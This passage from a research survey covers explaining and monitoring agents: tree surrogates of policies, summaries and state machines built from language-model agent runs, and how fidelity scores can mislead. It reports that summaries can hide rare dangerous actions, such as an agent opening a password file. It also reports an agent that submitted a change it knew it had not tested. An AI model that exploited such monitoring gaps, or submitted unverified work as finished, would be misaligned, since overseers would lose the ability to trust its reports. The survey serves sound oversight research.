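A language model can turn part of a decision tree into ordinary sentences. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first use DAgger to train a tree to imitate the agent, which is called *distilling* the policy. When someone asks about an action, their program follows the tree from the first question to that action and collects the conditions along the way. It then gives this *decision path*, a description of the environment and some examples to a language model, which writes an explanation.

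Zhang and colleagues describe the method as needing only observed states and actions. But DAgger also requires the agent's actions in states that the tree reaches, so a fixed log would not be enough and the agent must be available to run.

The main test was a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents followed a "search" strategy, exploring every room before doing anything else. Others followed a "rescue" strategy, dealing with rubble and victims as they found them. GPT-4 wrote explanations from the decision path, from examples of the agent's past states and actions, or from neither. A human expert then judged whether each explanation identified the agent's strategy. Some cases were ambiguous because the agent's current action fitted both strategies, although its next action would fit only one.

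| Agent's strategy | Situation | With decision path | With past examples | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Goal several steps away | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Search | Goal one step away | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Search | Ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescue | Goal several steps away | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue | Goal one step away | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Rescue | Ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |

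The path's contribution is clearest in the ambiguous cases. Without it, GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent on a rescue mission would rescue people as soon as possible, which was often right for the rescue agents but always wrong for the search agents. A path that checked only for unexplored rooms was enough to correct this error. Each percentage comes from only 20 cases, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 90 percent and zero is large.

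The path was less helpful for other questions. When a search agent was several steps from its goal, only 25 percent of the path-based explanations identified the goal. GPT-4 also had to predict each agent's next action from its own explanation. For rescue agents about to reach a goal, it was right in 40 percent of cases when given the path and 75 percent when given past examples. The path contains only the conditions behind the current action, which are little help in predicting what the agent will do after that action achieves the goal.

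The agents followed hand-written rules, so Zhang and colleagues could check the explanations against known intentions. A tree can probably imitate such rules more closely than it can imitate a neural network, so the results may be better than they would be for a trained agent.

In one study, 29 participants predicted the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. Their odds of being right were about four times as high with the path-based explanation as with none, and about 18 times as high as with a fixed template that wrote out the same kind of path. The template included the conditions from the tree, but participants could not use them well until the language model had interpreted them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the language model's explanations and a human expert's, although participants clearly preferred the expert's.

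The participants could not reliably detect false statements in the explanations. They also did not significantly prefer explanations generated from decision paths to those generated from past examples, although the path-based ones led to much better predictions. In interviews, some acknowledged that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of some other agent. Fluent text therefore makes errors harder to notice, whether the tree misrepresents the agent or the language model misrepresents the tree. Decision paths reduced the language model's false statements but did not eliminate them.

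### Policies that are readable from the start

All of these methods produce a second model that may behave differently from the agent. Milani and colleagues stress that an extracted explanation only approximates the policy and may fail in situations that did not occur in the training examples. They also argue that even a state machine that behaves the same way as the recurrent network it replaces does not show how that network works internally.

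The alternative is to train a policy that is already a tree, a set of rules or a short program. The operator can then read the policy the agent actually follows, so there is no imitation error. Saulières lists 54 works of this kind and 34 on surrogates. But 20 of the 54 concern hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy chooses among low-level ones, and only 12 of those 20 focus on making the policy readable.

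Readable policies are harder to train. Koul and colleagues could not train a high-performing Moore machine for Atari games from scratch, although they could extract one from a trained network. Bastani and colleagues found that an earlier method for learning trees directly failed even on cart-pole. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* addresses this by adding actions to the task, each of which queries one feature of the state. A neural network trained on the enlarged task chooses which features to query before it acts, and its choices form a tree. The method must be applied during training, so it does not help someone supervising an agent that is already trained. A readable policy may also be too long for the operator to learn, in which case they still need a simplified model of it.

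Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, make only the policy's inputs readable. Their agents choose actions from the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, called *concepts*, such as whether the ball in Pong is moving left. States with the same answers look identical to the policy, so choosing the concepts amounts to grouping the states. Raman and colleagues measure the difference between two states by

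*D*(*s*, *s*′) = max |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*′, *a*)|,

where the maximum is over all actions. The error ε of a set of concepts is the largest such difference between two states in the same group.

They illustrate this with four states in a loop. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and it earns 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3. One concept is whether the state's number is even. With it alone, the agent can stay in odd states and leave even ones, which is the best possible policy and earns 9.5 on average. The other concept, whether the number is divisible by three, groups state 1 with states 2 and 4, so the agent leaves state 1 when it should stay, and the average falls to 9.1.

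Raman and colleagues prove that the loss from using the concepts is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the concepts' error and γ is how much a reward one step later counts relative to an immediate one. This bound can be very loose. The averages in the example correspond to γ = 0.9, and the divisible-by-three concept then has an error of 1.9, so the bound is 380, but the actual loss is never more than 0.9 from any starting state. The bound is more useful for justifying a search for concepts with a small error than for predicting performance.

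Their algorithm selects a limited number of concepts from a list of candidates, aiming to leave as little difference as possible within the groups. They let it choose a quarter of the candidates and compared it with three simpler selection methods. When the agent received correct answers to the questions, the algorithm did best in four of five environments. Its lead over the next best method ranged from 5 percent in the Atari game Boxing to 159 percent in cart-pole. It did poorly in Pong.

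Concept selection partly answers the objection to extracted state machines, because every group has a description in terms that people chose. It would also help with the warehouse robot, whose policy needs a concept for the parcel's colour at the junction. Since concepts apply in every state, this one would also separate the two kinds of corridor state. But a person or a language model still has to supply the candidate concepts, and in these experiments a neural network turned the answers into actions. The three concepts allowed in cart-pole give only eight combinations of answers, so an operator could have a table showing the action for each. In Pong, the same rule allows 57 concepts, which give too many combinations to list in a table.

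## How is the behaviour of language-model agents summarised for the people who run them?

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model writes a message, usually some reasoning and a *tool call*, such as a request to search files or execute a command. Software called the *harness* carries out the call and returns the result, and the model writes its next message. A *run* is the full record of these messages, calls and results for one task. Commercial agents now work for hours or days on a task, according to the page for *Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that one run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and an operator may have thousands of runs.

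Methods for summarising game-playing agents cannot be applied directly to language-model agents. An abstract policy graph, for instance, needs yes-or-no features and a value function, which a language-model agent does not come with. Someone first has to turn the agent's text into a short list of named behaviours.

### From runs to a state machine

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build a state machine from recorded runs in four steps:

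1. Split each run into messages and give each one a label, such as "search" or "edit". The label usually comes from the name of the tool or command.
2. Arrange the labelled sequences in a tree, in which runs share a branch for as long as they begin the same way.
3. Merge all the points in the tree that the same label leads to. Each label thus becomes one state.
4. Count how often each label follows each state. Drop any transition that occurred only once in all the runs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

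Take a run that goes *user request, search, edit, search, execute*. The two searches become one state, so the diagram has a loop between "search" and "edit" and an exit to "execute". The estimated probability that label *a* follows state *q* is

*P*(*a* | *q*) = (*C*(*q*, *a*) + 1) / (total count out of *q* + number of labels),

where *C*(*q*, *a*) is the number of times *a* followed *q*. The added 1 keeps unseen events from having a probability of zero. If there are four labels and "search" led to "edit" six times and to "execute" twice, the probabilities are 7/12 for "edit", 3/12 for "execute" and 1/12 for each of the other two.

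This rule is much cruder than the merger table for the gearbox because it merges states regardless of what happens next. A search before the first edit and a search after it share a state even if the agent always follows them with different actions. The machine also allows sequences that never occurred, such as repeating the search-edit loop fifty times. We can learn little about the agent from the machine's size, because it always has one more state than there are labels. Cho and colleagues got 7 to 43 states from twelve public collections of runs because they had 6 to 42 labels.

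### Four agents checking security warnings

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) applies the same idea with labels that describe more than the tool an agent used. Taxi is a system for analysing runs in bulk, made by Rival, the company where Dar works. In the worked example, four agents with the same tools judged whether 2,737 warnings from programs that scan code for security flaws were real or false alarms, with at most 20 steps for each warning. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all models from 2025, and produced 10,515 runs with 87,140 steps in total.

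Taxi sorted the agents' steps into 29 behaviours, first by tool and then by details such as what the agent wrote that it was doing, what kind of file it was looking at, or how it justified its verdict. A coarser diagram with eight behaviours is easier to read and still shows differences between the agents. Gemini 3 Pro alternated between locating code and reading code away from the flagged line. Gemini 2.5 Pro often followed one attempt to recover from an error with another. Claude and DeepSeek tended to consult a tool that lists vulnerability patterns just before giving a verdict, which the Gemini models rarely did.

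Dar tested how well the 29-behaviour diagrams predict an agent's next behaviour by measuring the uncertainty about it in runs not used to build them. When the current behaviour was unknown, the uncertainty was about 4.2 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 18 equally likely options. Knowing the current behaviour reduced it to about 3.3 bits, or about 10 options, so the diagram removes roughly a fifth of the uncertainty. An operator using the diagram would still often guess the next step wrong, although some next steps are much more likely than others.

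Knowing the previous behaviour as well removed at most another 0.02 bits of uncertainty, so a diagram with a slightly longer memory would hardly be better. Behaviour could still depend on something much earlier in the run, like the parcel's colour in the warehouse example. Much of the remaining uncertainty probably comes from details the labels leave out, such as what the code contained.

Cho and colleagues report a much larger reduction, from 2.44 to 0.93 bits on average over five collections. Their labels mostly name tools and commands, which are easier to predict than purposes. The labels also cover user and tool messages, so some of the predictability must come from turn-taking, since a tool's result follows a tool call. A lower figure can therefore reflect less informative labels rather than a better model of the agent.

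The diagrams also do not show where the agents went wrong, so an operator would learn little from them about when to trust a verdict. Dar compared the proportions of each behaviour in different runs, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two models working on the same warning scored 0.58 on average, and one model working on two different warnings scored 0.29, so the task shaped the investigation more than the model did. But pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts on a warning scored only 0.022 lower than pairs that agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order and looked up the same pattern. One then called an unrestricted database volume a vulnerability, and the other called the warning a false alarm.

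All of this comes from a company describing its own system. Dar also helped create the benchmark. Rival had not released the software, so outsiders could not repeat the analysis.

### Similarity, patterns and judgement

The list of behaviours determines what the state machine can show. There are several ways to assign each step to a behaviour on the list, and Dar compares their costs.

| Method | What decides the group | Cost per step | After a change to the groups |
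|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | Closeness to the centre of a group | Low, paid once | Cheap |
| Pattern matching | Words or symbols in the text | None | Cheap |
| Decision model | A written definition | Medium | Run the model again |
| Generative language model | A written definition | High | Run the model again |

To group steps by text similarity, a program converts each step into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, and then looks for clusters. This method needs no definitions in advance, but similar text does not always mean similar behaviour. On the security runs, the clusters reflected what the code was about, such as database queries or redirects, rather than what the agent was doing. They did help show where the agents were accurate. All four agents were right only about a quarter of the time on warnings about network encryption, but almost always right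 when they identified code as third-party or not in production use.

Pattern matching works well on tool names and error messages, which agents repeat word for word, but it handles meaning badly. For example, a pattern meant to find the claim that an input is safe also matches a sentence saying that a safeguard stops one attack but not another. The patterns cost nothing to run on each step, but writing them takes work. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) needed 45 parsers and 184 action patterns to cover 126 configurations of software agents.

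A decision model picks an answer from a fixed list and gives a probability, without writing any text. Dar used one to check whether each of 1,546 "vulnerable" verdicts explained how an attacker could reach the flagged code, a distinction no pattern could have made reliably. Verdicts that included this explanation were right 18 percent of the time, and the others were right 9 percent of the time. Dar still calls the method experimental because Rival had not tested it across the whole system.

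Docent is the best-known tool that uses a generative model to read agents' runs. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) presented it for the research organisation Transluce in *Introducing Docent*. It finds problems that a success rate conceals. On InterCode, a benchmark of computer tasks, it showed that agents were calling software packages that were not installed. *Introducing Docent* reports that adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6 to 78 percent, so part of the agent's apparent weakness was a fault in the test.

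In the current version of Transluce's Docent, a model first checks each run separately against a written question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A second step groups the answers by cause (Transluce, *Analysis Plans*). The report cites the runs behind each claim, so an operator can check a claim without reading every run (Transluce, *Docent Agent*). Dar objects that having a language model read every run is too slow and expensive at production volumes, and that reading a sample leaves gaps. Dar has a commercial interest in criticising such tools, but the objection about samples holds, since a sample will usually miss a rare event.

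### Labels written by another model

In Taxi's simplest procedure, a language model names each cluster after seeing a few steps from near its centre. The name may not fit the steps at the edge, and the operator sees only the name. In a more careful procedure, an agent also reads steps from the edge, and splits or merges clusters before naming them.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, drew up a fixed vocabulary to avoid inventing new names for every collection. It has 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 detailed categories, and is based on 565 descriptions of agents in research papers. A language model goes through a run, marks passages that indicate a behaviour, labels each at all three levels, and keeps the quotation as evidence. It looks up difficult cases in a library of human decisions. The program then counts the labels and summarises each phase of the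 run.

In one failed run, the labels showed that the agent recognised it should test its change, noted that it could not, and submitted the change anyway. Gao and colleagues then found this pattern in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones, too few cases to establish a link with failure.

They also measured how far labellers agreed, using kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce.

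| Level | Three models with one another | People with one another | People with each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.79 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| 120 detailed categories | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.33 |

The three columns come from different passages, and the last from only 36, so small differences between them mean little. At the top level, people and models mostly agree with one another. At the most detailed level, the models agree with one another far more than people agree with the models or with other people. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that a detailed label is right, because the models may share a reading of the definitions that people do not. Gao and colleagues call a profile an interpretation and treat the raw runs as the primary evidence.

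Many of the labelled passages are also the agent's own description of what it is doing. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents for *From Watching to Steering*. These users doubted summaries written by the agents and preferred to see observable actions.

### New behaviour and rare behaviour

Categories become outdated when the operator switches to a new model, adds a tool or gives the agent different work. Taxi sorts new steps into the existing groups until someone publishes a new set. Text similarity assigns every step to the nearest group, so a new behaviour always gets the name of an existing group. Pattern matching and decision models can leave a step unassigned, so the operator could at least tell from a growing share of unassigned steps that the categories no longer fit.

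A summary can lose rare behaviour even if the agent never changes. Suppose an agent opens a file of passwords once in several thousand runs. The text describing this step resembles that of thousands of harmless ones, so a similarity method may put it under "reading configuration files". The procedure in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) initially leaves unusual descriptions ungrouped, but then adds them to the most similar cluster and merges the clusters into at most eight categories for each aspect of behaviour. Cho and colleagues' rule against transitions seen only once has a similar effect. It removes accidents from the diagram, but it can also remove a dangerous action that happened only once, because it relies only on counts.

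Collecting more runs helps slowly. Cho and colleagues show that to observe every transition at least once, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

*N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/δ)

runs, where *r* is the number of transitions and *p* is the share of runs in which the rarest one occurs. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, *p* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 693 runs. If the rarest transition occurs in one run in 10,000, it gives about 69,000. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that the agent stays the same throughout.

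An operator can instead use the state machine to search for runs to which it assigns a low probability. When Dar did this, the most unusual runs mainly involved test files, templates and configuration, and most ended with the warning correctly dismissed. An operator can use such a list to decide what to read first, but most of the runs on it will be harmless.

Grouping is better at exposing faults that are common but easy to miss. In one case from Rival's own use, a cluster of failed searches revealed that a tool was wrongly reporting "no matches" for valid search patterns. No single run looked broken, because the agents tried something else and often finished the task.

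### Tests with people who debug agents

Cho and colleagues tested whether their state machines helped a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, predict an agent's next step in customer-service tasks. It was right 27.6 percent of the time when given only the run so far, 52.2 percent when also given the full state-machine diagram, and 65.1 percent when given just the likely continuations from the current state. People might also do better with the likely continuations than with the full diagram, but this experiment doesn't show whether they would.

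Most of the studies with human participants examine displays of a single run. Yan and colleagues drew each run as a graph of recorded actions, with failures in red, and asked 20 people multiple-choice questions about what had happened and why. Accuracy was 95 percent with the graph and 76 percent with the ordinary log, and the average time per question fell from 99.7 seconds with the log to 44.0 with the graph. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer questions about runs with a new display and 145 seconds with an existing one.

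Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, tested summaries written by a language model at three levels, covering the overall plan, the actions within it and the individual operations. Twelve developers had 20 minutes to find out why a team of agents had failed. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with the summaries and 2.25 with a chronological log, and their confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5. Sheng and colleagues did not check the reported failures against an independent list of real ones, so the developers may have become more confident without becoming more accurate. The developers also agreed more often on what had failed, which could mean that the summaries helped them identify the real failures or that they all followed the same hints.

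The tasks in *AgentStepper* (2026) did have known answers. Participants had to find bugs in the software around two agents, and succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with the tool and 2 of 12 with ordinary logs. On general questions about a run, the median scores were almost the same, at 67 and 64 percent. The tool summarises each event in one sentence and also shows every change the agent made to the code. One bug stopped a change from being applied, although the agent had received a message reporting success. Participants could see that the code had not changed, which a summary of the messages alone would not have shown.

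## How is fidelity measured, and what can a high score hide?

A simplified model that people can read quickly may still misdescribe the system. Researchers measure its fidelity by comparing it with the system over a set of test situations and reducing the differences to a number. They can do this in several ways, and a model can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Five measures of agreement

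The simplest measure for a surrogate of a policy is the share of matching actions. If π is the agent's policy, *g* the surrogate and *S* a set of test states, then

*F* = (number of states in *S* where *g*(*s*) = π(*s*)) / (number of states in *S*).

*ReShap* (2026), which makes game-playing agents easier to interpret, uses this definition, as does *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026). Farooq and Iqbal trained simulated drones to find three targets on a grid while exchanging messages, then trained a decision tree to imitate each drone's network. On 20,000 situations set aside for testing, the trees for a team of five chose the same action as the networks 97.9 percent of the time.

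If the output is an amount, such as a torque or a price, exact matches are too rare to count. Researchers then often use the variance explained,

*R*² = 1 − (average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²) / (variance of *f*(*x*)),

where *f*(*x*) is the system's output for input *x* and *g*(*x*) is the surrogate's. A score of 1 means exact agreement, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always predicting the system's average output.

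A policy graph forecasts what happens next, so its test has to compare probabilities. Let *P*(*n* | *s*) be the true probability that the agent goes from state *s* to group *n*, and *P̂*(*n* | *s*) the graph's forecast. One measure of the error in state *s* is

*d*(*s*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*n* | *s*) − *P̂*(*n* | *s*)|,

where the sum is over all groups. The transition error is the average of *d*(*s*) over the test states. It matters that the comparison goes state by state. In the warehouse example, the graph gave a 0.9 probability of a left turn after the corridor, which is exactly right as an average over red and blue parcels. But the error is 0.1 for each red parcel and 0.9 for each blue one, so with 90 red parcels in 100 the transition error is 0.18.

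A surrogate that chooses actions can also be run in place of the system. The loss of reward is then *J*(π) − *J*(*g*), where *J* is the average total reward in a run. This loss is a poor substitute for a measure of agreement. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that a tree trained to imitate a network scored 5,023 on average in a simulated running task, against the network's 8,898. In a simulated moon landing, the tree scored 233 and the network 149. A perfect copy would have scored about the same as the network, so the tree's higher reward suggests it behaved differently. For this reason, *ORCAID* (2026) and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) both report reward separately from the difference between actions.

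Full control is stricter than any of these averages, because a model fails it if a forbidden mismatch occurs in even one possible sequence of events, however rare.

### What the complexity penalty decides

A larger surrogate can usually imitate the system more closely, so designers need a way to stop it from growing. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, give the usual objective, which is to choose the surrogate *g* that minimises

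*fidelity loss*(*g*) + λ × *complexity*(*g*).

The fidelity loss can be any of the errors above, and complexity can be the number of rules or the depth of a tree. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it, using the same kind of objective. Its loss gives more weight to inputs near the one it explains (*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, 2026). The constant α in CAPS has the same role as λ.

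λ is the amount of extra disagreement the designer will accept to make the surrogate one unit simpler. For example, one of Farooq and Iqbal's trees had about 1,800 questions and disagreed with the network in 2.1 percent of situations, while another had about 4,200 questions and disagreed in 1.7 percent. Adding λ for each question gives totals of 2.1 + 1,800λ and 1.7 + 4,200λ, which are equal when λ is 1/6,000. The larger tree therefore has the lower total only if the designer is willing to add more than 6,000 questions to remove one percentage point of disagreement. The mathematics does not determine that rate, which depends on how much the operator can learn and how much harm a wrong prediction would do.

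No operator will learn all 1,800 questions in the tree. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the 8 to 15 questions that lead to collision-prone decisions. But the fidelity score of 97.9 percent is for the whole tree, and the fidelity of an extract would have to be measured separately.

The penalty also works only if it covers everything the reader has to understand. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* notes that a larger tree can be easier to read than a smaller one if its questions are clearer. In the drone study, trees of the same depth matched the network 78.2 percent of the time when they used the drones' 14 raw measurements, and 97.9 percent when they could use 50 features designed by the researchers. Those features include message codes that mean nothing to a person, and a penalty on depth does not account for the effort of learning them.

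Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, identified a less obvious way that fidelity scores can leave out complexity. They studied explanations of image classifiers that list visual concepts, such as a car's wheel or window, with a weight for each. Scoring such an explanation requires a rule that turns the concepts back into a prediction. Earlier researchers had used the concepts to reconstruct the network's internal data, then run the rest of the network on that data to get the prediction. Some of the high scores therefore depended on calculations that a reader of the explanation could not do.

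Kumar and Ahuja instead used a simple weighted sum and counted errors on every possible answer, not just the top one. They then tested the scoring methods by gradually replacing the concepts with random ones. Only their own score fell as it should, and by that score many visually convincing explanations were unfaithful. Scores could be similarly unreliable when a language model stands in for the reader of a summary, since the model may predict the agent's next step from prior information about such agents rather than from the summary.

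### A rare action

Suppose a vehicle brakes hard in 10 of 1,000 steps, and an operator has two simplified models of it.

| Simplified model | Steps on which it agrees | Braking it predicts | Braking predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts hard braking | 990 (99%) | 0 of 10 | It makes none |
| Predicts hard braking 40 times | 970 (97%) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 40 |

The first model has the higher fidelity but is useless to an attendant who has to warn standing passengers. The second catches every case but gives 30 false alarms. If a missed braking does harm *m* and a false alarm does harm *c*, the first model's errors do 10*m* of harm and the second's do 30*c*, so the second is better whenever a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. The share of matching actions gives the two errors equal weight. An attendant who hears three false warnings for every true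 one may stop listening, which would increase the harm done by a false alarm.

Scoring each action separately reveals the first braking model's flaw. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses an *activation rate*, which is how often the surrogate's rules imply an action when the agent takes it. In a simulated road junction, the rate was high for speeding up and slowing down and lower for doing nothing. For hard braking, the first braking model has an activation rate of zero and the second has 100 percent. However, a model that predicted hard braking at every step would also score 100 percent, so the operator also needs the last column of the table.

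### Small errors over a long run

A drone mission lasts up to 200 steps, so a tree that agrees with the network on 97.9 percent of steps would disagree with it about four times in a full-length mission. If the disagreements were independent, the two would agree on every step in only about 1.4 percent of such missions.

Farooq and Iqbal give a bound on what this could do to a safety estimate. If the probability of a collision is *p̂* with the tree, the probability with the network is at most

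*p̂* + *H*ε,

where *H* is the number of steps and ε is the rate of disagreement. The reasoning is that the two can produce different outcomes only if they disagree at least once. With 200 steps and a rate of 0.021, *H*ε is 4.2. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound is worthless, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge.

Forecasts of transitions have the same weakness. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) proves that if *L* is the transition error, the average error in the predicted value is at most γ*L*/(1 − γ), where γ is how much the next step counts relative to the current one. For a transition error of 0.01, the bound is 0.09 when γ is 0.9 and 0.99 when γ is 0.99. If the value is a probability of reaching a goal, a bound of 0.99 rules out almost nothing, because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. Topin and Veloso measured longer forecasts directly,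 by comparing the graph's predicted distribution of actions several steps ahead with the true one.

Farooq and Iqbal also checked outcomes directly by running the original networks for 10,000 simulated missions. The trees had given a collision probability of 0.3 percent, and the networks' rate was 0.2 percent. The estimate for finding all three targets was further off, at 43.8 percent for the trees and 48.2 percent for the networks. They attribute the difference to where the disagreements occurred. Crowded areas accounted for 68 percent of them, and only 7 percent were within two cells of another drone.

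That 7 percent is a share of the disagreements, though, not an error rate. If the drones spent only 2 percent of their time that close together, the trees would be wrong at that range about three and a half times as often as on average. The simulation is better evidence that the collision estimate is sound, but it covers only missions with random starting positions.

### Which situations the test covers

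A fidelity score is an average, so it mostly reflects the situations that are most common in the test. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) shows how much this can matter for *local surrogates*, simple models that imitate a system only near one input. Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking groups of points and chose 50 inputs where the network gave the two groups nearly equal probabilities. Around each input, Burger generated 3,000 random points, fitted a surrogate to the network's probabilities, and tested it on 4,500 new points.

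| Distance from the chosen input | Share of test points | Average squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogates were supposed to explain what the network does at the chosen inputs, but they were least accurate there, with an error near those inputs twice the overall figure. The overall figure is correct, but more than three quarters of the test points used to calculate it lie far from the input the user asked about.

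The last column compares the surrogate with a reference that always predicts the same probability. Burger defines skill as

1 − (surrogate's disagreement) / (reference's disagreement),

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the reference. This comparison helps to interpret a score like the 99 percent in the braking example. If the reference never predicts braking, the first braking model has a skill of 0, which shows that its 99 percent is worth nothing. But the second model disagrees on 3 percent of steps and the reference on 1 percent, so its skill is −2. Skill exposes the empty model but still ranks the useful one below it.

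Test inputs can also be impossible. In another experiment, Burger created artificial census records by adding random noise to real ones, and about 73 percent of them broke a physical constraint, usually with a negative capital gain or loss. Keeping the natural correlations between the numbers made no difference. A surrogate's score on such records is weak evidence of how it will do on real people's records.

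For policies, the best states for training a simplified model may not be the best for scoring it. DAgger, which Zhang and colleagues used, trains a tree partly on states that the tree itself reaches. But an operator watches the agent, so the states the agent reaches matter most when scoring the tree, including any that are rare in the recordings.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested simplified models on unfamiliar data. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to complete sequences of brackets by choosing the right closing bracket from 20 types, with brackets nested up to ten deep. They then simplified part of the network's *attention*, the mechanism that selects which earlier symbols to use. In one version, they compressed the numbers that attention works with to a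 few dimensions.

The simplified network with four dimensions made the same prediction as the original almost every time on bracket patterns like those in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so anyone who had studied only the simplified version would have underestimated the original. A different simplification, which let the network attend to only one earlier symbol, matched the original on new patterns. On deeper nesting it did slightly better than the original, so it would have led people to expect too much of the original.

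The effect also appeared in networks trained to complete Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one component that helps to copy names used earlier in a program. On repeated names, the simplified network agreed with the original 75 percent of the time in Java and as little as 61 percent in other programming languages. Agreement did not visibly drop on more deeply nested Java code, so new kinds of data do not always reduce it. These were small networks, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might narrow some of the gaps. But a surrogate cannot be fitted to situations nobody has thought of, and accurate predictions would help operators most in those situations.

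### Matching a network without its accuracy

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) asks whether a surrogate that matches a network also captures what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the inputs, to the network's predictions. The linear surrogate explained 92 percent of the variance in the network's output. But it explained only 67 percent of the variance in actual costs, compared with 87 percent for the network.

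The surrogate's simplicity accounted for only part of the gap. Another linear model, trained directly on the costs, explained 78 percent. Much of the network's advantage over a linear model must therefore have been in the 8 percent of its output that the surrogate missed.

In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on middle-income areas. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 in those areas and almost the same in the richest ones. But its predictions were much less accurate than the network's in the middle-income areas and slightly more accurate in the richest, where the network had become less accurate.

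A surrogate is supposed to reproduce the network's mistakes. An operator who wants to know what price the network will quote needs that price, even if it is wrong. But a high fidelity score does not establish that the surrogate shows why the network works, or that both will be equally reliable.

### The same outputs from different inputs

Two models can also agree on an answer for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens between language models. Researchers who cannot look inside a commercial model often study an open one instead, and Chlenski and colleagues wanted to know when findings about the open model apply to the commercial one. Their "surrogate" is this open model, not a small imitation of the commercial one.

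Researchers gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions and recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes". They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the preference changed, which shows how much the model relied on that sentence. For each pair of models, they calculated the squared correlation, which is 0 if the two sets of numbers are unrelated and 1 if one predicts the other exactly.

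| What the researchers compared | Median agreement between models |
|---|---|
| Preference for "yes" | 0.72 |
| Effect of removing each sentence | 0.45 |
| Effect of removing single words | 0.17 |

Models that gave similar answers therefore often relied on different parts of the text. But part of the gap comes from pooling all the questions. Capable models mostly favour the correct answer, whether it is "yes" or "no", and this alone produces a high correlation between their preferences. Among questions that had the same correct answer and that both models got right, agreement was instead lower on the preference (about 0.2) than on the effect of removing sentences (above 0.5). Models therefore do not always agree more on answers than on reasons, but agreement on one still cannot substitute for agreement on the other.

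The open model Qwen 2.5-14B identified the sentence that mattered most to OpenAI's GPT-4o 82 percent of the time on questions where a single sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, and 47 percent of the time on the rest. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help tell the two kinds of question apart.

Burger found a similar effect with local surrogates of a single system. Shuffling the feature values in the sample used for fitting hardly changed the surrogates' error, but it changed which feature appeared most important in 16 to 20 percent of cases. Even drawing a new sample without shuffling changed the top feature in 8 percent of cases.

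### Faithful explanations that misled people

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can use the wrong input. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the data. The system outputs "yes" when the second input is positive, and the surrogate outputs "yes" when the first is. Their outputs always match on this data, although the surrogate leaves out the only input the system uses.

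Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested how people respond to such explanations. They asked 47 law students which facts a program should and should not use when it predicts whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and the facts they most wanted the program to use were earlier time in jail and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the other two, along with three sets of rules that imitated it. They then showed 41 of the students either the classifier's real rules or one of the imitations, and asked whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

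| Rules shown | Fidelity | Would trust the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own | 100% | 9.1% |
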